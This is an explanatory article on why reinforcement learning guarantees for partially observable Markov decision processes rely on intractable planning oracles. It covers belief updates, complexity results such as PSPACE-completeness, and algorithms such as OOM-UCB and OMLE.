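# Computational hardness of planning oracles in reinforcement learning for partially observable Markov decision processes

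## What is a partially observable decision process, and what would a planning oracle do?

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that must make a series of decisions without seeing the true state of its world. The agent might be a robot with poor sensors, a doctor who sees test results but not the disease, or a card player who cannot see the other hands. Operations researchers developed the model in the 1960s and 1970s. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that improve by trial and error, usually use it for problems where the agent lacks information it needs.

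Theorists have proved that an agent can learn to act well in many unknown POMDPs from a modest number of trials. In most of these proofs, the algorithm passes a fully specified POMDP to a subroutine that returns the best way to behave in it. Theorists call this subroutine a planning oracle and do not count its running time. Nobody knows how to build an efficient one for POMDPs in general.

### When the agent sees the state

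The Markov decision process (MDP) is the easier, fully observable model. It has S states, A actions and a horizon of H steps. At each step the agent sees the current state s, picks an action a and earns a reward R(s, a). The world then moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, which is called the Markov property. This property makes the problem easy because the agent gains nothing by remembering how it reached the current state.

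To find the best behaviour, work backwards. At the last step the best action in each state is the one with the highest immediate reward. One step earlier, the worth of an action is its immediate reward plus the average worth of the states it may lead to, and those numbers are already in hand. In general, with V_h(s) for the highest expected reward from step h onwards:

V_h(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) · V_{h+1}(s′) ]

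This is a Bellman equation, and solving it from the last step to the first is dynamic programming. Each backward step covers every combination of state, action and next state. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013) gives a bound of O(MN²) arithmetic operations for a comparable sweep over N states and M actions. The full calculation therefore takes about H·A·S² operations. For 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, that is a billion operations, which a laptop can do in seconds.

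### Hiding the state

A POMDP is an MDP in which the agent cannot see the state s. Instead, after each action the agent receives one of O possible observations, where observation o has probability Z(o | s) in state s. If the observation always equals the state, the model is an MDP. Definitions vary slightly. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, let the observation depend on the last action as well as the state. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, make the reward a function of the observation, so that the reward gives the agent no extra information about the state.

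The agent chooses each action based on its history, the list of all actions and observations so far. A policy assigns an action to every possible history. Its value is its expected total reward over the H steps, and it is epsilon-suboptimal if that value is within an additive epsilon of the best possible. Some deterministic policy always achieves the best possible value, so randomising does not help.

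The latest observation is not always enough to choose a good action. Kaelbling and colleagues discuss a robot that finds its way around an office building. If it reacted only to what it currently observes, it would do the same thing in every corridor that looks alike, so it has to remember some of its history.

What it needs to remember is the belief state, the probability distribution over hidden states given everything done and seen so far. Write b(s) for the probability of state s. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

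b′(s′) = Z(o | s′) · Σ_s b(s) · T(s′ | s, a) / Pr(o | b, a)

The sum moves the old belief forward through the transition probabilities. The factor Z(o | s′) then raises the probability of states that make the observation likely and lowers the probability of the others, and the denominator makes the result add up to one. If two histories lead to the same belief at the same step, the same action is optimal after both, because every future probability depends on the past only through b.

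### The machine example

Machine maintenance is among the oldest uses of the model, and Smallwood and Sondik (1973), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, used a simple case of it as their illustration. Here is a smaller one. A machine is either healthy or broken, and the operator cannot look inside. There are three actions:

- Run: a healthy machine breaks during the step with probability 0.1, and a broken one stays broken.
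- Repair: the machine is healthy at the next step.
- Inspect: the machine stands still for a step, so its condition does not change.

After every action a sensor shows either an alarm or nothing, and it is right with probability 0.85 whatever the machine's condition.

Suppose the machine starts healthy and the operator runs it. Before reading the sensor, the operator puts the chance of a fault at 0.1. Then the alarm sounds. Before the reading, the probability of a fault and an alarm was 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.085, and the probability of no fault and an alarm was 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135. The operator's belief in a fault is now 0.085 / 0.220, or about 0.39. A first alarm is more likely false than true, even with a fairly good sensor, because faults are rare.

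The operator runs the machine again. It may already be broken, or it may break during this run, so the probability of a fault rises to 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.1, or about 0.45. A second alarm raises this belief to about 0.82.

The belief depends on the order of the observations as well as the number of alarms, so an alarm count cannot replace it. An alarm followed by silence leaves the belief at about 0.13, while silence followed by an alarm leaves it at about 0.43 because the alarm is more recent.

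To choose actions the operator needs rewards. Let running earn 1 if the machine is healthy and lose 3 if it is broken, since a broken machine spoils material. A repair costs 0.8 and an inspection costs nothing. The operator learns the total only when the episode is over; otherwise the reward would give the state away. The Bellman equation now runs over beliefs instead of states:

V_h(b) = max over a of [ Σ_s b(s) · R(s, a) + Σ_o Pr(o | b, a) · V_{h+1}(b′) ]

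where b′ is the updated belief after a and o. With one step left, running is worth 1 − 4b, where b is the belief in a fault, so the operator should run only if b is below 0.25 and should otherwise leave the machine idle. With two steps left the values are these:

| Belief in a fault | Run | Inspect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.72 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.39 | −0.28 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 0.82 | −2.28 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

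Inspecting at a belief of 0.39 earns nothing itself. With probability 0.58 the sensor stays silent and the belief falls back to 0.1, where running on the last step is worth 0.6. If the alarm sounds again, the operator leaves the machine idle and loses nothing. Inspecting is therefore worth 0.58 × 0.6 ≈ 0.35, and it is the best choice only because of what the operator learns. An MDP has no counterpart to this, because its agent already sees the state.

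The amount of memory an agent needs to act well depends on how accurate its sensor is. Kaelbling and colleagues solved a problem in which an agent faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it and one with a reward. The agent can listen for the tiger, at a penalty, and what it hears is right with probability 0.85. The optimal policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. When they cut the accuracy to 0.65, this margin rose to five, so the agent had more to keep track of.

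### Two ways for planning to blow up

The Bellman equation on beliefs is correct, and for two steps it is a matter of arithmetic. The trouble is the number of beliefs.

One way to solve it is to go through every history. Each step adds one of A actions and one of O observations, so there are (A·O)^(h−1) histories at step h. The machine has A = 3 and O = 2, which gives 6^19 histories at step 20, or about 6 × 10^14. A single policy can reach only 2^19 of them, about half a million, because it fixes the actions and only the observations vary. But the planner has to compare policies, and this method does that by computing a value for every history. Golowich and colleagues put the computation required at (OA)^H. Writers on POMDPs call this exponential growth the curse of history.

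The other method is to plan over a grid of beliefs instead of histories. This works very well for the machine, whose belief is one number between 0 and 1. A grid in hundredths has only 101 points, so planning for 20 or 2,000 steps is easy. With more states, the grid quickly becomes too large. A grid in hundredths has 5,151 points for three states, about 4.6 million for five and about 4 trillion for ten. Even ten states is few, since a plant with ten parts, each healthy or broken, has 1,024. Golowich and colleagues give the computation needed to find an ε-suboptimal policy this way as (poly(H)/ε)^S, where poly(H) is a polynomial in the horizon H. This is exponential in the number of states S, whereas the method that uses histories is exponential in the horizon.

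The machine example is easy to solve, but larger problems of the same kind are not. Practical planners do better than either method on many problems by pruning or by working only on beliefs that are likely to come up. Most of these shortcuts either don't guarantee a near-optimal policy or still take exponential time in the worst case.

### How theorists measure hardness

Two slow algorithms do not prove that a fast one is impossible, so theorists address that question by sorting problems into complexity classes. Because they work with yes-or-no questions, they restate planning with a threshold. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues do this in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, where they ask whether a given POMDP has a policy with value at least a given number K. Finding the best policy is at least as hard as answering this question.

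P is the class of questions that a computer can answer in time polynomial in the size of the input. The threshold question for MDPs is in P, by the dynamic programming above. NP is the class of questions for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one that quickly. The standard example is 3SAT, which asks whether some setting of n true-or-false variables meets every condition in a list, where each condition joins three variables or their negations with "or", as in "x or y or not z". Checking one setting is quick, but there are 2^n of them. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, since a computer can try every proposed solution in turn and reuse the same memory.

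A reduction is an efficient translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. 3SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that exact planning in POMDPs is PSPACE-complete.

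Whether P, NP and PSPACE differ is still an open question. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) described proofs of VP≠VNP, an algebraic analogue of P≠NP, that Anthropic and OpenAI each released in November 2026. P≠NP itself remains unproved, though nearly all specialists believe it.

Quasipolynomial time, which is n raised to a polynomial in log n, lies between polynomial and exponential time. For n = 1,000, n³ is 10^9, n^(log₂ n) is about 10^30 and 2^n is about 10^301. A quasipolynomial algorithm can be much faster than an exponential one in theory and still be too slow to use in practice.

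P≠NP is too weak an assumption to show that a problem needs quasipolynomial time. Theorists have used a stronger one, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which says that no algorithm solves 3SAT with n variables in time 2^(o(n)), where o(n) is any function that grows more slowly than n. Suppose a reduction translates any n-variable 3SAT formula into a planning problem of size N = 2^√n. Then N^(log₂ N) equals 2^n, so a planner that runs in time N^(o(log N)) would solve 3SAT in time 2^(o(n)). Under ETH, no such planner exists.

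In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI models had disproved ETH, according to Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026). The translations from 3SAT are valid either way. A disproof changes how much they imply, depending on how fast the new 3SAT algorithms are. The planning problem above still has no polynomial-time algorithm if 3SAT still takes around 2^(n/log n) steps, but the argument no longer rules one out if 2^√n steps are enough. Hardness results that rest only on P≠NP or P≠PSPACE are unaffected.

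### Planning, learning and the oracle between them

So far, the operator has known the 0.1 and the 0.85. Planning means finding a good policy when all the parameters are known. In learning, the agent starts without knowing them and can only run episodes, see what happens and adjust.

Planning requires only computation, while learning also requires episodes, which may involve broken machines or patients. Suppose the operator repeatedly takes a new machine of the same type, runs it once from a healthy start, and sees an alarm in 22% of cases. That fits a breakdown probability of 0.1 with a sensor accuracy of 0.85, but it also fits 0.2 with about 0.97. Only a second run of each machine can distinguish the two explanations. The alarm then sounds in 28% of cases under the first and 37% under the second, and it takes a few hundred episodes to tell these rates apart with confidence. More computation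 can't replace those episodes. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) note in *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* that, in the worst case, learning a near-optimal policy takes an intractable number of episodes even with unlimited computation.

Learning is computationally at least as hard as planning. Anyone who knows the model's parameters can simulate episodes efficiently and give them to a learning algorithm in place of real ones. A learning algorithm that always ran in polynomial time would therefore also be a polynomial-time planner, so hardness results for planning carry over to learning.

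The reverse does not hold. Many learning theorists try to show only that an algorithm is sample-efficient, meaning that it needs a number of episodes polynomial in the size of the problem, however long it takes to compute. For the machine, such an algorithm might list the pairs of breakdown probability and sensor accuracy that fit the data so far, and plan for one of them. The planning uses no episodes, so the theorist can treat it as a single step, performed by an oracle, without changing the episode count.

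In algorithm theory, an oracle is a subroutine that an algorithm can call without counting the subroutine's work in its own running time. Theorists report that running time and the number of calls separately, which is a reasonable way to divide up a problem. For example, Moitra's *Reinforcement Learning without Intractable Oracles?* cites a method by Awerbuch and Kleinberg that makes a bounded number of calls to an oracle for maximising linear functions over a set of points. If the points represent routes through a road network, the oracle is a shortest-path program. Anyone can plug one in, and the real running time then includes the number of calls times the time per call.

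A planning oracle takes the tables of a POMDP and returns an optimal or near-optimal policy. No polynomial-time algorithm can implement the exact version unless P equals PSPACE. Every problem in PSPACE reduces to exact planning, so one call could decide whether any 3SAT formula of moderate size is satisfiable. An analysis that counts each call as one step therefore leaves out most of the computation. It is also unclear how the oracle would return the policy, because a table of actions for the machine already needs half a million entries at step 20.

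The sample-efficiency theorems still hold. They show that the data contain the information needed to act well, but not whether any computer could extract it in time. This gap is wide, and it also exists outside POMDPs. Moitra writes, "Modern RL is generally built on computationally intractable oracles." Work on unknown POMDPs usually assumes an optimistic planning oracle, which is stronger than a planner because it searches a set of candidate POMDPs for the one with the highest achievable value.

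## Which oracles do the learning guarantees assume, and why?

Theorists who study unknown POMDPs start by asking how many episodes an agent must run to find an epsilon-suboptimal policy. In the worst case, this number grows exponentially with the horizon, so they usually look for a condition on the POMDP that makes it polynomial, and then for an algorithm that achieves the polynomial bound. The two best-known algorithms of this kind explore in the same way, which requires an optimistic planning oracle.

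### The combination lock

Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, proved the exponential lower bound with a POMDP that works like a combination lock. Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, describe a simple version. Every step has a good state and a bad state, and each episode starts in the good one. At each step, one of the A actions is correct and leads from the good state to the next good state. Any other action leads to the bad state, from which the agent cannot return to a good state. The two states produce the same observations until the last step, when the agent earns 1 if still in the good state and 0 otherwise.

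The agent therefore learns from an episode only whether its whole sequence of actions was right. There are A^(H−1) sequences, and a failure with one gives almost no information about the others, so the agent can do no better than try them one by one. With 4 actions and 20 steps, there are 4^19 sequences, or about 3 × 10^11.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues use a harder version, in which the correct action sequence is rewarded with probability 1/2 + ε and every other sequence with probability 1/2. The agent has to try each sequence about 1/ε² times to notice the difference, which gives a lower bound of order A^H/ε² episodes. The bound holds even if the agent only has to match the best memoryless policy, which chooses actions from the current observation alone.

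A planning oracle would be no help here. Anyone who has the lock's tables can read off the correct actions, so planning is trivial.

### Conditions that rule the lock out

The lock is hard because its observations are useless, so the natural remedy is to require useful ones. Jin, Kakade and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs*, did this with a condition on the emission matrix Z, which has a column for each state, a row for each observation, and Z(o | s) as its entries. They require the POMDP to be undercomplete, which means that it has no more states than observations (S ≤ O). They also require the smallest singular value of Z to be at least some α > 0 at every step. This second requirement means that for every vector x,

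‖Zx‖₂ ≥ α‖x‖₂

where ‖·‖₂ is ordinary Euclidean length. If x is the difference between two beliefs, Zx is the difference between the observation probabilities they predict. Two beliefs that are far apart must then predict noticeably different observations. Liu and colleagues named this the α-weakly revealing condition.

For the machine with a sensor of accuracy 0.85, α is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7. An accuracy of 0.65 gives 0.3, and a sensor that guesses at random gives 0. In the lock, α is 0 at every step except the last.

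α can be 0 even when every state has a different observation distribution. Suppose that state 1 always shows red, state 2 always shows green, and state 3 shows either with equal probability. An agent that is sure it is in state 3 expects the same observation distribution as one that thinks states 1 and 2 are equally likely, so an observation cannot distinguish these two beliefs and α is 0.

Jin and colleagues showed that both halves of their assumption are needed. They built a lock with two good states, two bad states and only two observations, which carry no information until the end. Its emission matrix has no small singular values, but the lock has more states than observations, and learning it takes on the order of A^(H−1) episodes. They then split one observation into four interchangeable ones. The lock now has five observations for four states but is just as hard to learn, because the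 extra observations add no information and α is 0.

Liu and colleagues extended the condition to overcomplete POMDPs, which have more states than observations. In these, a single observation can't distinguish all beliefs, but several in a row may. They replace Z with a larger matrix that gives, for each state, the probability of every possible run of the next m observations under every sequence of m−1 actions. The POMDP is m-step α-weakly revealing if the S-th largest singular value of this matrix is at least α. The number of episodes needed then includes a factor of about A^m, and they proved that a factor of A^(m−1) is unavoidable. The lock shows why, since its states become distinguishable only at the end of the episode. There m must equal H, so the number of episodes is again exponential in H.

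*Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) shows that problems in which the agent can choose to measure the hidden state satisfy the two-step condition with α = 1. Golowich and colleagues use a closely related condition, γ-observability, which requires that any two beliefs a distance d apart give observation distributions at least γd apart, where distance is the sum of absolute differences. In the undercomplete case, Liu and colleagues proved that γ lies between α/√S and 4√O·α, so the two conditions are interchangeable for most purposes.

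### OOM-UCB

Earlier algorithms for unknown POMDPs assumed that the agent reaches every state often enough whatever it does. Jin and colleagues dropped that assumption, so their algorithm, OOM-UCB ("observable operator model with upper confidence bound"), must explore to find states that are hard to reach.

The first difficulty is that the tables of a POMDP describe states that the agent never sees, so it can't estimate them by counting. Jin and colleagues therefore rewrite the model in terms of observations. Let Z_h be the emission matrix at step h, T_h(a) the matrix of transition probabilities for action a, and Z_h† the pseudoinverse of Z_h, which undoes the effect of Z_h. For each action a and observation o they define a matrix, the observable operator:

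B_h(a, o) = Z_{h+1} · T_h(a) · diag(Z_h(o | ·)) · Z_h†

From right to left, the factors do four things to a list of predicted observation probabilities. They turn it back into a belief, weight each state by its chance of producing o, move the result through the transitions for a, and convert it into predictions for the next observation. If b₀ lists the probabilities of the first observation, the product

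B_{H−1}(a_{H−1}, o_{H−1}) ··· B_1(a_1, o_1) · b₀

gives the probability of seeing the whole sequence o_1, …, o_{H−1} followed by each possible last observation, when the agent plays the actions a_1, …, a_{H−1}.

After the machine's first run, an alarm has probability 0.22 and silence 0.78. The matrix for "alarm, then run again" turns (0.22, 0.78) into (0.102, 0.118), the probabilities of an alarm followed by another alarm and of an alarm followed by silence. A learner can estimate all four probabilities by counting. Correcting for the sensor's errors involves dividing by α = 0.7, which is harmless. With a sensor of accuracy 0.51, α would be 0.02, and dividing by it could increase counting errors fiftyfold, which is why α appears in the bounds.

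The algorithm keeps a confidence set Θ, a collection of POMDPs that are still plausible. At first it contains every POMDP of the right size that meets the α condition. Round k then goes as follows:

1. **The oracle call (line 4 of the algorithm).** Find the POMDP in Θ_k with the highest achievable value, and the policy π_k that achieves it.
2. For every step h and every pair of actions, run an episode that follows π_k up to step h−2 and then plays the two actions. Record the observations at steps h−1, h and h+1.
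3. Remove from the set every POMDP whose matrices B_h(a, o) don't fit the accumulated counts of these observations, within a tolerance for chance.

After K rounds the algorithm outputs one of the policies π_1, …, π_K at random.

The argument that this works is called optimism. With high probability, the set always contains the true POMDP. The oracle maximizes over the set, so the value it returns is then at least the optimal value of the true POMDP. If π_k does badly in the true POMDP, the chosen model must have mispredicted the observations, and the new episodes are evidence against it. The agent may never learn the tables for states that are very hard to reach, but those states are visited so rarely that they hardly affect the value of any policy.

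The proof needs a number of rounds of order

H⁴S⁶A⁴O³ · log(HSAO/ε) / (α⁸ε²)

with (H−1)A² episodes in each, and the output is then epsilon-suboptimal with probability at least 2/3. This is polynomial, but it is not small. Take a problem of the machine's size, with 2 states, 3 actions, 2 observations, 20 steps and α = 0.7, and aim to come within 10% of the largest possible total reward. The formula gives about 5 × 10^12 episodes, leaving out constants and the logarithm. It is a worst-case guarantee, and the algorithm might need far fewer.

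Jin and colleagues acknowledge that line 4 may have no polynomial-time implementation. They avoid it in one special case, where the starting state and the transitions are deterministic. A fixed sequence of actions then always leads to the same state, so the agent can repeat a sequence until it knows the distribution of the next observation, and treat two sequences as reaching the same state if their distributions match. This recovers the model, and dynamic programming then finds a policy in polynomial time. The method needs states with distinguishable observations, so it doesn't solve the lock example.

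### Optimistic Maximum Likelihood Estimation

Liu and colleagues kept the optimism and simplified the rest. Their algorithm, Optimistic Maximum Likelihood Estimation (OMLE), has no observable operators in its instructions, although the proof still uses them. It starts from the same set of weakly revealing POMDPs and repeats three steps:

1. **The oracle call (line 3 of the algorithm).** Find the POMDP in the set with the highest achievable value, and its policy π_k.
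2. Run π_k for one episode and store the policy with everything the agent did and saw.
3. Keep the POMDPs θ that satisfy

Σ log P_θ(episode) ≥ max over θ′ of Σ log P_θ′(episode) − β

Here P_θ(episode) is the probability that POMDP θ gives to a stored episode under the policy that produced it, and the sum runs over all episodes so far. A model stays in the set if it fits the data almost as well as the best model. The margin β is the number of model parameters, H(S²A + SO), up to logarithmic factors.

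The number of episodes needed is polynomial in S, A, O, H and 1/α, and grows as 1/ε². OMLE's regret, the total shortfall of the policies it runs compared with always running the best one, grows like √T over T episodes. For overcomplete POMDPs, a variant follows π_k for the first h steps and plays random actions for the rest of the episode, for each h in turn. This collects the sequences of observations that the m-step condition relies on, and the bound becomes polynomial in A^m.

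Later work, including *Partially Observable RL with B-Stability* (2022), proved much tighter bounds for OMLE under a broader condition, without changing the algorithm much. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared the best of these bounds with new lower bounds that apply to every algorithm. The table omits factors of H and logarithms, and assumes that O is at least of order SA.

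| Condition | Episodes that suffice | Episodes that any algorithm needs in the worst case | Best possible growth of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step revealing | S²OA / (α²ε²) | S√O·A / (α²ε²) | √T |
| m-step revealing, m ≥ 2 | S²OA^m / (α²ε²) | (S^1.5 + SA)·√O·A^(m−1) / (α²ε²) | T^(2/3) |

For the machine-sized problem, the full version of the upper bound gives about 1.6 × 10^8 episodes, again ignoring constants and logarithms. This is about 30,000 times fewer than the bound for OOM-UCB. In the one-step case, the upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of S√O, which is 100 for a problem with 10 states and 100 observations.

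Regret grows as T^(2/3) in the multi-step case because the agent may have to take poor actions to find out what state it is in. Suppose it explores for n episodes and then commits to the policy it has found. Exploration adds about n to the regret, and the policy falls short by about 1/√n in each remaining episode, so the total is about n + T/√n. This is smallest when n is about T^(2/3). Chen and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on this rate while keeping the other factors in the regret polynomial.

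*Optimistic MLE* (Liu, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2022) extended the same algorithm to many more problems. These include POMDPs with continuous observations, where the number of episodes needed no longer depends on the size of the observation space, and POMDPs in which the last few actions and observations determine the state.

These guarantees are mostly for episodes of fixed length. *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* (Zhang, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results for POMDPs that run forever. Recent spectral methods, which estimate the model from correlations between successive observations, achieve √T regret in this setting, but only in the undercomplete case. Existing near-optimal methods for the setting mostly work by recovering the model's tables. The paper therefore bounds how far a model's tables can be from the truth if the model fits the data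 nearly as well as the true one, and the bound also covers overcomplete POMDPs. It holds however the model is found, but finding one is a separate non-convex problem, since the likelihood can have many local peaks.

### What the oracle has to compute

The marked lines of OOM-UCB and OMLE are the same calculation:

(θ_k, π_k) = argmax over θ in Θ_k and over all policies π of V^π(θ)

where V^π(θ) is the value of policy π in POMDP θ. This is the optimistic planning oracle, and it is at least as hard as planning. If the set contains a single POMDP, the maximum over θ disappears and what remains is to find the best policy for that POMDP. The confidence sets never shrink quite that far, but as data accumulate they close in on models that behave like the true one, so the call comes to resemble planning in the true POMDP.

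This argument shows only that the oracle call is at least as hard as planning in weakly revealing POMDPs, because every POMDP in the set is weakly revealing. The classical hardness proofs use POMDPs without that restriction. Golowich and colleagues give a quasipolynomial-time planner for observable POMDPs, so planning in a single POMDP from the set is easier than in the general case. But their planner takes one POMDP at a time, and the oracle still has to search the set.

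The set is awkward to search because it is not convex. In a convex set, the average of two members is also a member, and many efficient optimisation methods depend on that. Suppose the set contains the machine with its 85% accurate sensor. Then it also contains the same machine with the names "healthy" and "broken" swapped throughout, because swapping names changes no prediction. In the swapped model, the state called "healthy" sets off the alarm 85% of the time. The average of the two sensors shows an alarm half the time in either state, so its α is 0 and it is outside the set.

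Liu and colleagues mention the obvious method of laying a fine grid over the confidence set and solving every POMDP on it, which they say takes e^Ω(HS²A + HSO) time. For the machine-sized problem, HS²A + HSO is 320, and e^320 is about 10^139, so there would be too many POMDPs to go through even if solving each one took no time.

An approximate oracle is enough if its value is within ε′ of the true maximum, because the optimism argument then loses only ε′ per round. A local search that gets stuck at a poor model doesn't guarantee this. It may report a value below the optimal value of the true POMDP, and the algorithm can then settle on a bad policy and never collect data that reveals the mistake.

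### Weaker oracles

Some algorithms need less than this. The table runs roughly from the least demanding oracle to the most demanding.

| Oracle | What it computes | Known difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless planning | The best memoryless policy for one known POMDP | NP-hard |
| Planning | The best policy of any kind for one known POMDP | PSPACE-complete |
| Posterior sampling and planning | A POMDP drawn at random according to its probability given the data, then the best policy for it | As hard as planning, plus the sampling |
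| Optimistic planning | The best pair of POMDP and policy over a whole set | At least as hard as planning, plus a non-convex search |

Azizzadenesheli, Lazaric and Anandkumar (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning of POMDPs using Spectral Methods*, built their algorithm on memoryless policies, which help with estimation as well as planning. If the agent's action depends only on the current observation, then what it sees before, during and after a given step are independent given the hidden state and action at that step. A spectral method can then recover the POMDP's probability tables from how often observations occur together. The algorithm's regret over N steps is of order D·S^1.5·√(A·O·R·N), where R is the number of possible rewards and D measures how long the agent needs to get from one situation to another.

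The regret is measured against the best memoryless policy, which can be much worse than the best policy overall. The analysis also assumes that every policy under consideration keeps visiting every state and trying every action, which excludes the lock, where one wrong action is fatal.

Their algorithm, as first stated, is also optimistic and maximises over a set of POMDPs and all memoryless policies. In a footnote they offer a less demanding alternative: draw many POMDPs at random from the set, find the best memoryless policy for each, and keep the best result. They say that with enough draws the extra regret is only of order √N. They don't say how many draws are enough, and a high-dimensional set could need a great many. The algorithm needs few oracle calls, since it recomputes its policy only about log N times.

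An oracle that plans for a single given POMDP is enough when random actions explore well enough. Jin and colleagues describe an algorithm by Guo, Doroudi and Brunskill for POMDPs where a few random actions reach every state with reasonable probability. The agent acts at random until it has estimated the model, and then needs a plan only for that model.

Posterior sampling replaces the search over the set with a random draw. The agent starts with a probability for each possible POMDP, updates it as data come in, draws one POMDP and follows the best policy for it. Models that are still plausible can still be drawn, so the agent explores without optimism. The draw is also hard to compute exactly, because the hidden states can follow S^H different paths in an episode and the exact posterior has to account for all of them. Practical versions therefore approximate it. The guarantees are also weaker.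 Liu and colleagues point to an analysis by Jafarnia-Jahromi and others that assumes either that the candidate models are easy to tell apart or that the agent's estimates of beliefs and transitions succeed. Liu and colleagues think these assumptions remove much of the difficulty of learning.

### The case for assuming an oracle, and the case against

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues defend their oracle in another footnote, noting that the assumption is common in research on bandits, which are decision problems without a changing state, when the subject is exploration rather than optimisation. The case for studying exploration separately from computation is fairly strong. The lock shows that exploration can fail for reasons unrelated to computation, so a theorist who wants to know when it fails has to set computation aside. The oracle-based papers settled that question for large classes of POMDPs,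 with lower bounds that hold for every algorithm. Jin and colleagues add that nobody should expect an efficient algorithm for their whole class, since planning is already hard.

The comparison with bandits is limited, though, because many bandit oracles are existing fast programs, such as a shortest-path program for a road network, while no such program exists for optimistic planning in POMDPs.

Golowich and colleagues object that assuming an oracle merely sidesteps the computational problem and leaves practitioners without an algorithm they can run. If a heuristic planner replaces the oracle, the guarantee no longer applies, because its proof uses the exact maximum or something provably close to it. Golowich and colleagues' own algorithm, BaSeCAMP, uses no oracle and runs in quasipolynomial time. It also needs quasipolynomially many episodes, which Liu, Netrapalli and their co-authors consider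 a drawback.

I would give the objection more weight when someone presents such a theorem as a learning algorithm than when they claim only to show how much data a problem requires.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) still uses this oracle. It proves a new regret bound for settings with an adaptive opponent, using an algorithm that takes the same maximum over policies and a confidence set. The paper calls this step computationally challenging in general. It suggests posterior sampling with a planner as a practical replacement, but proving a regret guarantee for that version is an open problem.

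*From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) instead counts the planner's mistakes in the regret. The algorithm represents its belief by a sample of possible states, called particles, and plans by simulating forward from them. The regret bound has separate terms for errors in the estimated model, the limited number of particles, the limited number of simulations, and a planning shortcut called QMDP. QMDP treats the hidden state as if it became visible after the next action, so it undervalues actions whose only use is to gather information, such as inspecting the machine. Using more particles and simulations shrinks the corresponding terms but doesn't remove the bias from QMDP. The guarantee applies to a procedure that someone can run, but it is a weaker guarantee of how good the final policy will be.

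## How hard is it to compute an optimal policy exactly?

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that exact planning in POMDPs is PSPACE-complete. They also proved that the threshold question is P-complete when the agent sees the state, which suggests that parallel computers can't speed it up much, and NP-complete when the agent sees nothing. Planning is harder with partial information than with none because the plan has to specify how to respond to that information.

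### Satisfying a formula blind

The blind case is hard because a POMDP can contain a 3SAT formula. Take a formula with n variables and m clauses, where a clause is one of the "or" conditions, and build this game:

- At the start, the world picks one of the m clauses at random and hides the choice.
- At step i, the agent sets variable i to true or false. If this makes the hidden clause true, the world moves to a "satisfied" state and stays there.
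- After n steps the agent earns 1 if the world is in the satisfied state and 0 otherwise.

The hidden state contains only the clause and the next variable, or the fact that the clause is satisfied. The game therefore has about m·n states, and a computer can write down its tables quickly.

The agent sees nothing, so its policy is a fixed list of n truth values, one for each variable. The policy's value is the fraction of clauses that this assignment satisfies. If the formula is satisfiable, some policy has value 1. Otherwise, every assignment fails at least one clause, so no policy has value above 1 − 1/m.

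For example, take the four clauses (x or y), (x or not y), (not x or y) and (not x or not y). No setting of x and y satisfies all of them:

| x | y | Clause that fails | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | not x or not y | 3/4 |
| true | false | not x or y | 3/4 |
| false | true | x or not y | 3/4 |
| false | false | x or y | 3/4 |

Suppose the agent first sets x to true. It now believes that the hidden clause is satisfied with probability 1/2, is (not x or y) with probability 1/4, and is (not x or not y) with probability 1/4. Either choice of y satisfies one of these last two clauses and fails the other. Without the clause (not x or not y), setting both variables to true would have value 1.

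If the agent could see the clause, it would always earn 1, since it could pick a setting that suits that clause. Hiding the clause forces one setting to work for all of them. (Clauses with two variables are only an illustration, since fast algorithms exist for them. The same construction with all eight clauses on three variables gives 7/8 for every plan.)

A polynomial-time planner for blind POMDPs would therefore solve 3SAT. Planning for blind POMDPs is also in NP, because a computer can check a proposed list of actions by updating the distribution over states one step at a time.

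### Adding observations

To get from NP to PSPACE, the reduction uses quantified formulas, in which some variables carry "there is" and others "for every". For example, "for every x there is a y such that (x or y) and (not x or not y)" is true, because y can be the opposite of x. If the quantifiers are swapped to "there is a y such that for every x", the formula is false, because y has to be fixed before x. Deciding whether formulas with many alternating quantifiers are true is PSPACE-complete.

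The only change to the game is that a fair coin now sets the "for every" variables, and the agent sees each result before it sets its next "there is" variable. The clause stays hidden. The agent can earn 1 on average only if its choices satisfy every clause for every sequence of coin tosses, which is possible exactly when the quantified formula is true.

In the example, an agent that sees x first plays the opposite value for y and always earns 1. If y comes first and the agent sets it to true, (x or y) is satisfied, but (not x or not y) is satisfied only if the coin makes x false. The value is then 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, and setting y to false gives the same value.

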